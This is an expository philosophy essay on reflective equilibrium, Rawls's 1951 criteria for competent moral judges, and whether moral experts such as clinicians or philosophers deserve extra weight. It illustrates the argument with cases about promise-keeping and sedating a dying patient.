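# Moral Experts, Reflective Equilibrium, and Intuitions Beyond Accepted Moral Frameworks

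## Reflective equilibrium and Rawls's competent moral judge

Reflective equilibrium is a method for justifying moral principles, and also the state in which the method ends. A person using it starts from moral judgments she already holds, looks for general principles that would account for them, and changes one or the other wherever they disagree, until they agree. The term comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, who used the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971) to defend two principles for a just society. He pointed to a precedent in logic. Nelson Goodman had argued in 1955 that rules of inference and particular inferences justify each other, since people drop a rule that licenses an inference they cannot accept, and drop an inference that breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*,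 reflective equilibrium is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

The method's results depend on the judgments it starts from. In his first version of the procedure, twenty years before the book, Rawls admitted only the judgments of people he called competent moral judges. The book drops this class of people. This leaves open whether some people judge moral matters better than others and, if so, whether a moral theory should rely more on their judgments than on everyone else's.

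### The method in one case

Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. She is confident that it would be wrong to stay away because a more enjoyable invitation turned up, and that if she came upon an injured cyclist on the way, it would be right to take him to hospital and miss the move. She looks for a principle behind these judgments and first tries "always keep your promises". This explains the first judgment but contradicts the second, so she must give up that judgment or change the principle. She is far surer about the cyclist than about the word "always", so she changes the principle to "keep your promises unless breaking one would prevent more harm than it causes".

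The new principle also applies to cases Anna was not thinking of. She has promised to repay a wealthy aunt by June, and has always thought it all right to pay late because the aunt would hardly notice. Paying late prevents no harm, so the principle requires her to pay on time. This time Anna looks harder at her judgment. She notices that she profits from it and that she would resent a debtor who treated her the same way, so she withdraws it. Rawls thought people were especially likely to withdraw a judgment that conflicts with a principle when they find an explanation for the judgment that undermines their confidence in it.

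In a third case, Anna promised a dying friend that she would give his savings to his sailing club, but a hospital could prevent more harm with the money. Her principle now permits her to break the promise, yet she judges that she must keep it. She could add a clause about urgent harm to the principle, or she could keep the principle as it is and conclude that her loyalty to her friend is misleading her. The method doesn't determine which she should do. Rawls allowed that people's initial judgments, or the course their reflection takes, may affect the equilibrium they reach.

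When Anna's principle and her judgments finally coincide, she is in reflective equilibrium. Rawls called this state an equilibrium because principles and judgments agree, and reflective because the person knows which principles her judgments conform to and where those principles come from. A new case or argument can upset the equilibrium.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls added an imaginary situation to the procedure, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society, their talents or their idea of a good life. He then compared the principles they would choose with his readers' convictions. If the two did not match, he could revise the convictions or redescribe the situation. He treated some convictions, such as the injustice of religious intolerance and racial discrimination, as "provisional fixed points" that any theory must fit,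 though even these remained open to revision. He thought people were much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and authority, and he hoped the principles would guide them there.

### Which judgments, and how far reflection reaches

Rawls wanted reflective equilibrium to start from considered judgments, which a person makes with the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. She knows enough, is not frightened or upset, and has no stake in the answer. Anna's opinion about her aunt's money is a moral judgment, but it is a poor starting point because she stood to gain from it.

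A moral intuition differs from a considered judgment, although critics of the method often use the two terms interchangeably. An intuition is a judgment that a person has not, as far as she can tell, inferred from any principle or argument. Anna's certainty about the cyclist may well be both. But a snap reaction in anger is an intuition and not a considered judgment, and a conviction reached by careful argument may be a considered judgment without being an intuition.

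Rawls also distinguished two degrees of adjustment, which philosophers now call narrow and wide reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person fits principles to her initial judgments, allowing small corrections, and ends up with a tidier description of her existing moral outlook. In the wide version, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any relevant background theories, and her outlook may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy aims at the wide version. He doubted that anyone could complete it, since nobody can examine every possible theory, so he settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals.

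*Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä, 2022) illustrates wide equilibrium with an imaginary woman called Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She suspects that envy or ignorance lies behind her belief that the American economy is unjust, so she sets it aside. She keeps the belief that hard work deserves a reward. But she also believes that every event has a determining cause and that this rules out moral responsibility, which makes it hard to see how anyone deserves anything. In a narrow equilibrium this clash might never come up, since a view about causation is not a moral judgment, but in a wide one Oona has to deal with it. She trusts her ethics more than her metaphysics, and then meets an argument that people can be entitled to things without deserving them. She concludes that hard work entitles a person to a reward.

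None of this explains why the starting judgments deserve trust. Philosophers use the term "initial credibility" for the reason, if any, to believe a judgment before it has been brought into agreement with anything else. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that novels are coherent too, and that if a set of moral convictions has no more standing than fiction, making it more coherent does not improve its standing. T. M. Scanlon has answered that the justification lies in the process of finding out more about one's judgments and modifying some of them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight, 2006) gives a more modest reply. It argues that if a person still holds a judgment after clearing it of obvious distortions, this is weak evidence for the judgment, which can be decisive when no other evidence is available.

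Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more to Brandt. They doubt that coherence can make a set of beliefs credible if none of them was credible to begin with, and they conclude that it only strengthens credibility that the starting judgments must already have to some degree. This seems right, and it is why the question about experts matters. If certain people judge a class of moral cases reliably, then we have a reason to believe their judgments about those cases that does not depend on coherence. Kauppinen and Hirvelä remark that Rawls may have been relying on such a reason in 1951, if competence in a subject brings some reliability.

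### The procedure of 1951

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide, at least in some cases, which of several conflicting interests should prevail. He took inductive logic as his model. Just as logicians look for criteria that determine how far evidence supports a theory, he thought moral philosophers should look for principles that determine which claims deserve preference. He held that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether such a procedure exists, not on whether values exist as objects, whether emotions cause moral judgments, or how far moral codes vary around the world.

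The procedure begins by picking out people. A competent moral judge has four marks, each to a sufficient degree.

Rawls's competent moral judge must first have at least normal intelligence, by which he meant roughly what intelligence tests measure. Second, she must know what an average intelligent person knows about the world and the usual consequences of common actions, and the particular facts of any case on which she gives an opinion.

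The third mark is reasonableness, for which Rawls gave four tests. A reasonable person is willing to use the standards of inductive logic to decide what to believe. She looks for reasons on each side of a moral question. She keeps an open mind and will reconsider an opinion when someone offers new evidence or reasons. Finally, she tries to know her own emotional, intellectual and moral leanings and to allow for them, without ignoring her biases or assuming that they must determine her judgment.

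The last mark of a competent judge is sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. This comes best from experiencing the goods in question firsthand. Nobody can do that for every human interest, so the judge must be able to imagine what an interest means to those who have it, without judging its worth by her own preferences. She then considers all the conflicting interests together and weighs each as carefully as if it were her own.

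Rawls admitted that these characteristics are vague and that some people will be borderline cases, but he thought the type was familiar. People call such individuals "reasonable" or "impartial" and want them as arbiters when their own interests are at stake.

Even a competent judge sometimes judges badly, so Rawls then set seven conditions that her judgments must meet to count as considered.

| Condition on the judgment | Rawls's reason |
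|---|---|
| The judge is safe from any foreseeable consequences of her verdict, such as punishment. | Fear obstructs justice. |
| She does not stand to gain from the verdict in any immediate and personal way. | So does partiality. |
| The case involves an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that is not especially difficult and is likely to arise in ordinary life. | People have had the chance to reflect on problems they know. |
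| She has inquired carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak. | Without the facts, a just decision is luck. |
| She feels certain of the verdict. | It is more profitable to study judgments that seem right to their makers than judgments that seem confused even to them. |
| Competent judges at other times and places have judged similar cases the same way. | Nobody should be confident of a judgment on which competent people disagree. |
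| She did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. | A principle cannot be tested honestly on judgments that it produced. |

Having defined both classes, Rawls set everything else aside. "No other judgments", he wrote, are of any concern.

The next task is to find principles that fit the competent judges' considered judgments. Rawls called a set of principles an explication if any competent person who applied them deliberately would reach, case by case, the same verdicts that the judges had reached without them. An explication is not a theory of what moral words mean or what causes moral judgments. It fails if there is a considered judgment that it contradicts or cannot reproduce.

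A good fit is only the first of four tests a principle must pass. Rawls included it because he thought the judgments of many competent people about many cases were more likely to contain whatever moral insight there is than principles a philosopher might make up alone, because individual quirks should cancel out. The second test is whether competent judges come to accept the principle after free criticism and discussion. The third is whether it settles existing and new disputes in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable. Rawls mentioned the long argument over punishment, and compared this test to the requirement that a scientific theory predict facts nobody yet knows.

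The fourth test works in the opposite direction. A principle passes if, when it conflicts with some considered judgments, competent people come to feel that the judgments are at fault. Rawls's example was blame. People often blame others for characteristics they could not have changed even if they wanted to. When reminded of the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for such things, many will decide that the rule is right and their blame was wrong. The principle gains further support if someone can trace the discarded judgment to a factual mistake or a narrow bias. This 1951 test already includes the two-way revision that makes reflective equilibrium more than a summary of existing opinion.

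Rawls expected no principle to pass all four tests completely. He thought ethics would have to proceed piece by piece, with principles that fit limited areas of judgment.

### Why he drew the lines there

Some of these restrictions seem arbitrary without an explanation of their purpose, such as the rule that a judge's competence must not depend on which principles she accepts or which verdicts she gives.

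1. One reason to accept a principle is that competent judges, without consulting it, decide cases as it would have them decide.
2. Suppose that competent judges are, by definition, the people who decide cases in that way.
3. Then their agreement with the principle follows from the definition, whatever the principle happens to be.
4. So their agreement is no reason to accept it.

If a utilitarian counted as competent only those who decide every case by total happiness, the agreement of all competent judges would be no evidence for utilitarianism. Rawls therefore chose traits that, in ordinary experience, help people find things out in any field, and added the habits of imagination he thought fair decisions require. He contrasted this with ideologies, which restrict knowledge of justice to a race, a class or an institutional group because of features with no known connection to knowledge. The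 contrast also counts against some modern proposals, because a professional title or a post in a philosophy department is membership of a group. By Rawls's standard, such a position is not evidence of competence until someone shows that people who hold it judge better.

The low bar for intelligence rests more on an assumption than on an argument. Rawls supposed that moral insight, if it exists, belongs to the normally intelligent person as much as to the brilliant one. He also concluded that, since a competent judge needs no training in logic or mathematics, moral principles must be expressible in ordinary language that an average competent person can grasp. But a competent judge needs more than normal intelligence. The judge must also make a conscientious effort to know their own prejudices and be able to weigh a stranger's interest like their own. These traits are uncommon, and Rawls said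 that the people who fit his description show them to a "comparatively pre-eminent degree".

Rawls counts a verdict as a considered judgment only if competent judges agree on it. He imagined a case that a third of them decide one way and a third the opposite way, while the rest do not know what to say. None of those verdicts is a considered judgment, because there is no reason to think that any of them is correct. The rule depends on Rawls's ban on choosing judges for their opinions, since agreement among people selected for their answers would be worthless as evidence. Agreement among people selected for their habits of mind is some evidence, though weaker if they all grew up with the same prejudices, which is presumably why Rawls looked for it across different times and places. The rule also excludes disputed questions from the starting material until principles drawn from the agreed cases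 are tested on them. And if a person sees a wrong that no other competent judge has yet seen, her verdict is not a considered judgment, even if she is right.

Later philosophers have ignored Rawls's exclusion of hypothetical cases more completely than any of his other conditions. Invented cases such as runaway trolleys and experience machines are now standard material for reflective equilibrium, but his 1951 rules excluded them, and would also exclude Anna's cyclist unless she had really met him. Rawls wanted judgments on problems that people have lived with and had the opportunity to think over, and people have no such experience of an outlandish story. He kept to this policy when illustrating his own principles of justice, using decisions that seemed a settled result of discussion among "moralists, jurists, and other persons who have given thought" to the question rather than imaginary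 examples. For example, the Inquisition defended its persecution of heretics on the ground that they increase the number of the damned. One of Rawls's principles forbids denying a person's claim unless there is good evidence that it would interfere with someone else's. There was no such evidence about damnation, so the persecution was unjust. Rawls's procedure therefore does give people with training a role here, as a source of well-discussed examples.

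Rawls requires a competent judge's judgments to be intuitive, which means that she may not work them out from the sort of principle under test. She may still investigate at length, think through the consequences of each option, and even rely on a common-sense rule, such as the rule that promises ought to be kept. Later writers have used the restriction on principles to challenge philosophers' own judgments.

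### What changed in 1971

Rawls dropped the competent judges in *A Theory of Justice*, although he remarked in a note that he was following the general point of view of his earlier paper. He now assumed that everyone past a certain age who has the necessary intellectual capacity develops a sense of justice in normal social circumstances. The philosopher's task, at least at first, is to describe this sense of justice. Rawls compared it with the sense of grammar that lets native speakers recognize well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules. Linguists need elaborate theories to describe what every speaker does with ease. The comparison gives little support to the idea of moral experts, because linguists know more about grammar than other native speakers do, but their judgments about which sentences are well formed are no better as evidence.

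The conditions now apply to the judgment. Rawls discarded verdicts that people give hesitantly, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. The remaining judgments are made in circumstances where the common excuses for error do not apply. He kept the 1951 requirements of confidence and freedom from fear and personal gain, but this account does not require that the case be real, that other competent people agree, or that no principle have guided the verdict.

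Dropping the agreement requirement changed the method. In 1951 the data were the shared verdicts of a class of people, which anyone could in principle collect. In 1971 Rawls did not ask whether one person's considered judgments would lead to the same principles as another's. For the purposes of the book, only the views of "the reader and the author" count, and he used other people's opinions "only to clear our own heads". The question about experts therefore changes from whose judgments belong in the data to why anyone else's judgment should move a person who is trying to bring her own convictions into equilibrium. Part of the old standard remains, however. A considered judgment requires the ability to reach a correct decision, which depends on the person as well as the circumstances, and Rawls wrote at one point that a good beginning would be to characterise one "(educated)" person's sense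 of justice.

One criticism of the confidence condition bears on any filter on judgments. Knight described two principles, P and Q, that give opposite verdicts on the same ten cases. Somebody accepts all ten of P's verdicts, though without much confidence. She is completely sure of one of Q's verdicts and has no confidence in the other nine. If only confident judgments may enter, Q wins by one judgment to none. Knight objected that the filter prevents anyone from weighing the one firm conviction against the ten weak ones, though he allowed that the firm one might outweigh them. The same objection would apply to a rule that excluded every judgment from a non-expert. If lay judgments are worth less, they can be included and outweighed.

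### Knowing the facts of the case

In 1951, Rawls set a modest standard of intelligence for the competent moral judge, but he also required the judge to know the particular facts of the case. The ethicist Bert Musschenga has observed that ordinary people constantly face complex moral problems they do not know enough about to form a considered judgment, so Rawls's competent judge begins to resemble an expert.

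A harder case than Anna's promise shows what Rawls has in mind. A doctor finds that a patient has a hereditary heart condition and promises him not to tell his family. The patient's sister may have the condition too. Should the doctor warn her? Most people can see that keeping the promise risks serious harm, but few know how likely the sister is to be affected, whether a test would help her, how often reluctant patients relent when a doctor asks again, or what patients stop telling their doctors once doctors break confidences. Without those facts, their opinions don't meet Rawls's conditions, however fair-minded they are.

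A non-expert might still be able to judge, since somebody could tell them the facts. Rawls's own conditions require careful inquiry before the verdict, and juries do something similar in court. The case for moral expertise needs the further premise that a briefing cannot convey everything a good judge must know, perhaps because it takes practice to notice which details matter. Technical knowledge is not enough either. Musschenga (2009), in *Empirical ethics and the special status of the practitioner's judgements*, held that being a medical expert does not make a doctor a moral one, and that only the moral exemplars among practitioners qualify.

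Rawls also limited the idea by subject. *A Theory of Justice* is about what he called the basic structure of society, meaning how the constitution, the economy and other major institutions distribute rights, duties and advantages. Musschenga doubts that there are moral experts on that subject whose judgments Rawls could have given a special place. The doubt is reasonable, because a doctor who keeps or breaks confidences repeatedly sees the results, while nobody gets that kind of experience with constitutions. There are experts on taxation and constitutional law, but it is hard to name anyone whose training makes her a better judge of whether inequality is fair. If Musschenga is right, Rawls's move away from a special class of judges suited his subject, but medicine or the treatment of laboratory animals might be different.

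### Three strengths of the question

The proposal that moral experts' judgments should count for more can mean quite different things. Suppose clinicians with long experience of hereditary disease, whom everyone accepts as good moral judges in that field, think the doctor should warn the sister after telling the patient he intends to, while most laypeople who hear the story think the promise binds him.

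On the exclusive view, only the clinicians' judgment enters the process, and principles of medical confidentiality have to fit their verdicts alone. The *Outline* has the same structure, but many people could meet its standard of competence. Defenders of the exclusive view have the most to prove, because they have to show that lay judgments should be given no weight at all. The view also conflicts with an influential account of the method. Scanlon, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, holds that reflective equilibrium is incompatible with singling out any class of judgments in advance as justified on some other basis, and with leaving out any class of considered judgments. A defender could reply that uninformed lay opinions are not considered judgments, but that reply does not apply to laypeople who have been properly briefed.

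The weighted view counts both judgments but gives the clinicians' more initial credibility. If a candidate principle conflicts with a lay verdict, we give up the verdict fairly readily, but we are more likely to revise the principle if it conflicts with the clinicians' verdict. Enough lay judgments, or a good enough argument, could still outweigh the clinicians' verdict. Anyone who holds this view needs a reason to think the clinicians more reliable, and the reason cannot be that they give the right answers, since the inquiry is meant to find those answers. Scanlon's objection is weaker here, provided that the extra weight results from reflection. A wide equilibrium includes background theories, and one of those may be a theory about who judges well and under what conditions.

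On the advisory view, the clinicians' judgment gives a layperson who disagrees a reason to look again, but it has no special weight. She asks what they have noticed and perhaps discovers that she had never thought about the sister's children. If she finds nothing she had missed, her own judgment stands. This is close to what Rawls meant in 1971 by using the opinions of others to clear one's head. Knight likewise wants people to take others' moral judgments seriously while keeping the final decision for themselves. One can accept the advisory view without believing in moral experts, because a patient or a novelist might prompt the same second look. Experts would stand out only if they raised, more often than other people, considerations that she had missed and on reflection thought important.

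## Who might count as a moral expert

A moral expert, in the sense used here, is someone who is better than ordinary competent people at some moral task. A person may excel at one such task and be no help with another, so anyone who wants to give experts' judgments extra weight has to say what the experts are good at.

Suppose a man in his seventies is in hospital, dying of lung cancer, and probably has a week to live. He is terrified of suffocating, and the usual drugs no longer ease his breathing, so he asks the staff to sedate him so deeply that he will not wake again. Once sedated, he will not eat or drink, and his daughter thinks this amounts to killing him slowly. The doctors want advice before they decide, and several people might claim to be qualified to give it.

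### Judges, practitioners and analysts

Cholbi (2018) reports in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that the philosopher Julia Driver has distinguished three kinds of moral expert. Expert judges reach correct moral judgments more often than other people, expert practitioners act well more often, and expert analysts have more insight into the nature of morality. Similarly, one person may speak French fluently, another may know its grammar thoroughly, and a third may write fine French poems. All three are experts in French, but none of these abilities guarantees the others.

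On the ward, an expert judge who has heard the facts is more likely than most people to be right about whether to sedate the man. The expert practitioner might be a night nurse who tells him honestly what sedation involves and makes sure someone sits with his daughter. An analyst can explain the difference between giving a drug to end a life and giving it to relieve suffering while foreseeing that death may come sooner. The analyst can also say what else a person must accept if she relies on that difference, but may still have no idea what the doctors should do.

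In *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce borrow an example to distinguish acting well from explaining well. Julie is honest and kind, and she reliably does the right thing because she responds to what matters in the situation. When asked why, she shrugs and says it was just the right thing to do. The paper concludes that a community needs both people like Julie as examples to follow and advisers who can explain hard cases, but that nobody has to be both.

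Reflective equilibrium starts from judgments, and Julie makes judgments even though she cannot defend them. Her conduct shows what she thinks a situation calls for. But a nurse who sees that she ought to challenge a consultant and is too timid to do it may be an excellent judge despite being a poor practitioner. So if practitioners deserve special attention at the start of the process, it is because of the judgments behind their conduct.

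### From novice to expert

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an industrial engineer at Berkeley, thought moral philosophers had concentrated on deliberation and neglected most of moral life. For example, people sense that someone is embarrassed and change the subject without consulting a principle or making a decision. In *Towards a phenomenology of ethical expertise* (1991), the brothers suggested that people acquire this ability in five stages, much as they learn to drive or play chess.

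A novice driver follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner has heard enough engines to use a looser maxim, such as changing up when the motor sounds as if it is racing. A competent driver notices more than she can handle, so she chooses a goal, attends only to what is relevant to it, and feels relief or alarm at the result. After many such experiences she becomes proficient and can sense on a wet bend that she is going too fast, but she still has to work out whether to brake or ease off. An expert lifts her foot from the accelerator without having to work this out.

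To show how little experts depend on calculation, the Dreyfuses asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to add up numbers he heard as beeps, about one a second, while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. The experiment tested only one player, in a game with clear winners, but it suggests that experts can choose well without conscious analysis.

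Their moral example is a child who has learned never to lie. A killer asks her where her friend is, and she tells him. She regrets this and learns to make an exception when the truth would seriously hurt someone. That rule also fails in some situations, and with enough experience she learns to lie or tell the truth as the situation requires, without consulting a rule. On the ward, a junior doctor might work through the hospital's sedation protocol line by line, while a nurse with twenty years' experience sees at once that this man means exactly what he says, or that he really wants company at night.

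The Dreyfuses thought that experts sometimes deliberate. An expert who is unsure about a familiar kind of case reconsiders how she came to see it as she does, looks at details she had ignored, and talks to people who reached a different conclusion. She relies on abstract principles only when a case is unlike any she has met, such as a choice between survivors in a lifeboat, and the Dreyfuses expected her decisions in such cases to be crude.

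For his 1951 procedure, Rawls wanted verdicts on ordinary cases from people who were not consciously applying principles, and experts as the Dreyfuses describe them give such verdicts. He then hoped to find principles that would reproduce the verdicts. But the Dreyfuses held that no principle can capture what an expert has learned, and that two experts with different histories may respond differently even to identical situations. If the Dreyfuses are right, the experts' verdicts would often fail Rawls's requirement of agreement, and any principles drawn from the remaining verdicts would mainly help beginners.

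A more serious difficulty is telling whether a moral expert has succeeded. A driver who misjudges a bend finds out by skidding, but in ethics, according to the Dreyfuses, expert performance means doing what people already accepted as ethical experts do and approve. They admitted that this is circular but did not think the circularity vicious. I find this hard to accept for the ward. If the senior staff there have long been in the habit of sedating difficult patients early, they will train their juniors to feel comfortable with it, and by this standard the juniors will become experts. Bina and colleagues make a related objection, that a person who conforms perfectly to the morality of her own time may strike the next generation as disrespectful or unjust.

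In *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, Musschenga (2009) adopts the psychologist Robin Hogarth's view that practice improves intuitions only if the learner gets prompt and accurate feedback. Without it, people can grow confident in responses that are wrong. A nurse gets good feedback on whether a drug relieved a patient's breathlessness, but mostly gets the opinions of colleagues and relatives on whether it was right to sedate him.

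### If almost everyone is an expert

Musschenga reads the Dreyfuses as holding that anyone who has had a normal, successful moral education is a moral expert. Their article is less definite, since it also mentions talent, long experience and the wisest people in a culture. But it mostly describes ordinary decency, which most adults manage, so his reading seems fair. Musschenga objects to the word "expert" and would rather call such people morally competent. By the Dreyfuses' standards, he argues, his driving licence makes him an expert driver, although he could not compete with a Formula I racer.

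If nearly every adult is a moral expert, the proposal to give experts' judgments extra weight makes little difference, because nearly everyone's judgments would get it. The proposal makes sense only if some people are better at a particular task than people with ordinary moral competence. Musschenga asks whether health professionals perform specialised tasks in medical ethics better than other morally competent people do.

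Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, call ordinary people experts. They follow the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who tie expertise to tacit knowledge, which people use without spelling it out. Some of it is rare, like a physicist's, and some is nearly universal, like the knowledge needed to cycle in traffic. On this account, everyone who makes moral judgments competently belongs to a community of experts, and moral philosophers are specialists within it. Musschenga would use different words, but he could accept most of this. Neither position settles whether the specialists judge particular cases better.

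In *The Psychological Foundations of Everyday Morality and Moral Expertise*, the psychologists Narvaez and Lapsley make that question easier to ask by breaking moral competence into parts. They describe a group of skills for each of the four processes that James Rest had identified in moral behaviour. Musschenga sets out what people with these skills do better than others, and each of these abilities has an obvious use at the dying man's bedside.

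| Group of skills | What a skilled person does | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical sensitivity | Reads a situation quickly and accurately and sees what part she might play in it | She notices that the man asks for sedation only when his daughter has left the room. |
| Ethical judgment | Sees the crux of a complex problem and has many patterns of reasoning to draw on | She realises that a great deal depends on whether anything else could ease his breathing. |
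| Ethical motivation | Keeps her attention on doing what is right | She does not favour sedation because the night shift is short of staff. |
| Ethical action | Stays focused and takes the steps needed to finish the job | She gets a palliative specialist to come that evening. |

Sensitivity and judgment are the skills that matter most for the starting points of reflective equilibrium. Ghislaine van Thiel and Hans van Delden expect moral wisdom from people who live and work in a practice. Musschenga expects it only from the moral exemplars among them, and thinks that doctors and nurses acquire these skills to an unusual degree through training in medical ethics or by working on their own moral sensitivity.

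He also thinks the Dreyfuses' account is incomplete because they treat an expert's deliberation as private and doubt that she can ever accurately explain her decisions. The nurse may be right about the dying man, but his daughter will want to hear reasons, and a committee cannot examine the nurse's feeling. People who disagree need skills of argument and justification, which philosophers claim to teach.

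### The case for philosophers

The best-known defence of philosophers as moral experts is a short article by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In *Moral Experts*, Singer (1972) answered colleagues who denied that there was any such expertise.

1. No society has a perfect and undisputed moral code, and values conflict, so a good person must sometimes work out what to do.
2. To work it out, she must gather facts, select the relevant ones, combine them with a basic moral position and allow for her own bias.
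3. People who know moral concepts and arguments, and have time to inquire and think, will do this well more often than people who lack these advantages.
4. Moral philosophers have both the training and the time.
5. So moral philosophers should reach right or soundly based conclusions more often than other people.

Singer's example was whether to eat meat. A person deciding this should find out how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and what a vegetarian diet would do for human health and the world's food supply. She should also remember that she may want to answer yes because she likes meat.

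On the ward, premise 4 gives philosophers less of an advantage than Singer needed, because the doctors know more of the relevant facts and experiments have found moral philosophers to be as susceptible as other people to some biases. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) adds that having time to think is not a mark of expertise. If two people reach the same conclusions from the same starting points, the slower one is not the greater expert. That leaves skill in combining facts with a moral position as a possible basis for philosophers' expertise. For this skill, the phrase "right or soundly based" covers two different achievements, since a person can reason flawlessly from a false principle.

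Mintz-Woo distinguishes strong from weak moral experts. Strong moral experts know, or at least reliably believe, the correct normative position, meaning the correct combination of moral theories, principles and judgments. From this and the relevant facts, they reliably infer correct and important moral conclusions. Weak moral experts know a set of positions that people consider potentially correct and can reliably infer what follows from each, without knowing which is correct. The difference resembles that between a sound argument, which is valid and has true premises, and an argument that is merely valid.

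He claims only weak expertise for philosophers. A political scientist or a literary critic might hold the correct position just as reliably, and even if one profession were right more often, he sees no reliable way to find out which, a difficulty known as the credentials problem. Many other philosophers claim more for their profession. According to Bina and colleagues, a survey of more than four thousand philosophers found that nearly half credit philosophers with both superior analytical skills and better knowledge of what is right to do in particular cases. Almost 40 per cent credit them with the analytical skills alone.

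*From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (Singer, 2015) gives an example of what a weak expert can do, close to the question on the ward. It concerns the doctrine of the sanctity of life, which gives all human life equal worth whatever its quality. The Roman Catholic Church holds this doctrine but allows doctors to withdraw a respirator from a patient who has irreversibly lost consciousness, on the ground that the treatment is "extraordinary" or its burden disproportionate. Singer argues that these terms rest on a judgment about the quality of the patient's life, which the doctrine forbids. He concedes that a believer could regain consistency by keeping the respirator running. If Singer's analysis is correct, the believer must give up one of her beliefs, but the analysis does not settle which one.

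Cholbi requires much more of a moral expert. He understands experts as people whose testimony others ought to trust. A moral expert must therefore know considerably more about right and wrong than commonplaces such as the presumption against deception, and her advice must deserve the trust of people who know less. He argues that both requirements depend on moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, a moral expert must accept it and appeal to it when she gives advice, and the same holds for any other theory. The Dreyfuses would deny this because they think theory belongs to the early stages of learning.

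We cannot use Cholbi's conception to decide whose judgments to use in reflective equilibrium, whatever its merits as an account of advisers. We would need to know the correct theory to recognise the experts, but the method is supposed to help us find that theory. Rawls avoided this circularity by refusing to define competent judges by the principles they accept.

In 2019, Schaefer and Savulescu proposed a test that also avoids it. As Bina and his co-authors describe it, a reliable moral judge reasons logically, understands moral concepts, knows the empirical facts, is willing to revise her opinions, understands other people's points of view and avoids bias. The list resembles Rawls's description of a competent judge, with more emphasis on concepts and logic. Schaefer and Savulescu think philosophical approaches are at least somewhat reliable, but nothing on their list requires a philosophy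 degree, and some nurses would do well on it.

### Reasons for doubt

Other philosophers have denied that moral experts can exist, or that philosophers are among them. Their reasons differ considerably, and some count against only one kind of expertise.

Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it and so is not really a case of knowing. In his view, a person can stop caring about the difference but can't forget it as she might forget a language. He concluded that the honest man is not "even a bit of an expert at anything". *Moral Experts* replies that honesty is comparatively simple until it conflicts with something else. Someone overpaid by a rich man, for example, may care deeply about doing right and still make the wrong choice between telling him and giving the money to famine relief. Ryle's point fits everyday decency far better than it fits the case on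 the ward, where the staff and the daughter disagree even though they all care.

A. J. Ayer held in 1949 that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false. He thought that moral philosophy analyses what people are doing when they make these judgments, and is therefore neutral about conduct, and that it was "silly, as well as presumptuous" for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue. If Ayer was right, there are no strong experts in Mintz-Woo's sense, because there is no correct position for them to know. There could still be weak experts, because a person can base an attitude on a factual mistake, or accept a principle without seeing what it requires of her, and someone else may be better at pointing this out. Singer observed that even C. L. Stevenson, who developed a similar theory, did not imply that anyone's moral views are as good as anyone else's.

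In 1940 C. D. Broad gave the more modest reason that moral philosophers have no information about right and wrong that the public lacks. Singer quoted this remark in 1972 as a denial of moral expertise and later found it more puzzling. It comes from an essay on conscientious objectors in which Broad himself argued that the tribunals judging their sincerity had an almost impossible task, and that this was a strong reason against setting them up. Broad also thought that a moral philosopher should clear up confusions in people's moral beliefs and see whether the beliefs form a coherent system. If they don't, people are under pressure to change them, so Broad left room for analysts even though he expected little practical benefit from them. He once compared using ethical theory to act rightly with using the mathematics of a golf ball's flight to play golf. If the comparison is apt, it counts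 against looking to theorists for good practice, but leaves open whether some people are better than others at acting rightly.

Bernard Williams objected that if ethics had experts, a student who had not followed a professor's reasoning would still have some reason to accept the conclusion on the professor's authority. He assumed that nobody really believes this. Many philosophers share his discomfort, which Bina and colleagues trace to the idea that making a good moral decision requires grasping the reasons that make it right. An expert's verdict alone does not supply those reasons. This argument concerns how laypeople should use experts, and it does not show that no one has better moral judgment than others. An expert can also meet part of the worry by explaining her reasons.

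David Archard's objection is the most relevant to reflective equilibrium. He argued that moral philosophers build on common-sense morality, the maxims that ordinary people already know and use, so they cannot claim a command of moral judgment that others lack. Cowley argued similarly that any educated person knows the main considerations about euthanasia, and that a philosopher who ranks one above another relies on intuition like everyone else. Priaulx and colleagues answer that Archard treats expertise as an exclusive authority to pronounce on morality, which hardly anyone claims for philosophers. They also point out that he wants philosophers to coach other people until they see why a better judgment is better, which is hard to do without some expertise.

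Their reply is sound but limited. People can share a starting point and differ greatly in how well they reason from it, which is why Bernward Gesang called philosophers "semi-experts". But if philosophers take their starting judgments from commonly held moral views, Archard has given a reason not to favour philosophers' judgments as the starting point for reflective equilibrium.

### Inputs and later reasoning

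The distinction between weak and strong experts has precedents in bioethics. Mintz-Woo lists a 2008 paper by Steinkamp, Gordijn and ten Have among the works that draw the same distinction, or a similar one, under other names. In a hospital, the distinction suggests a division of labour in which doctors and nurses judge what a patient's situation calls for, and the ethicist works out what those judgments commit them to. The ethicist then doesn't need to be better than the others at judging, for example, whether to sedate the patient. The doctors and nurses, however, must be good moral judges of such cases, and their professional roles do not establish that they are.

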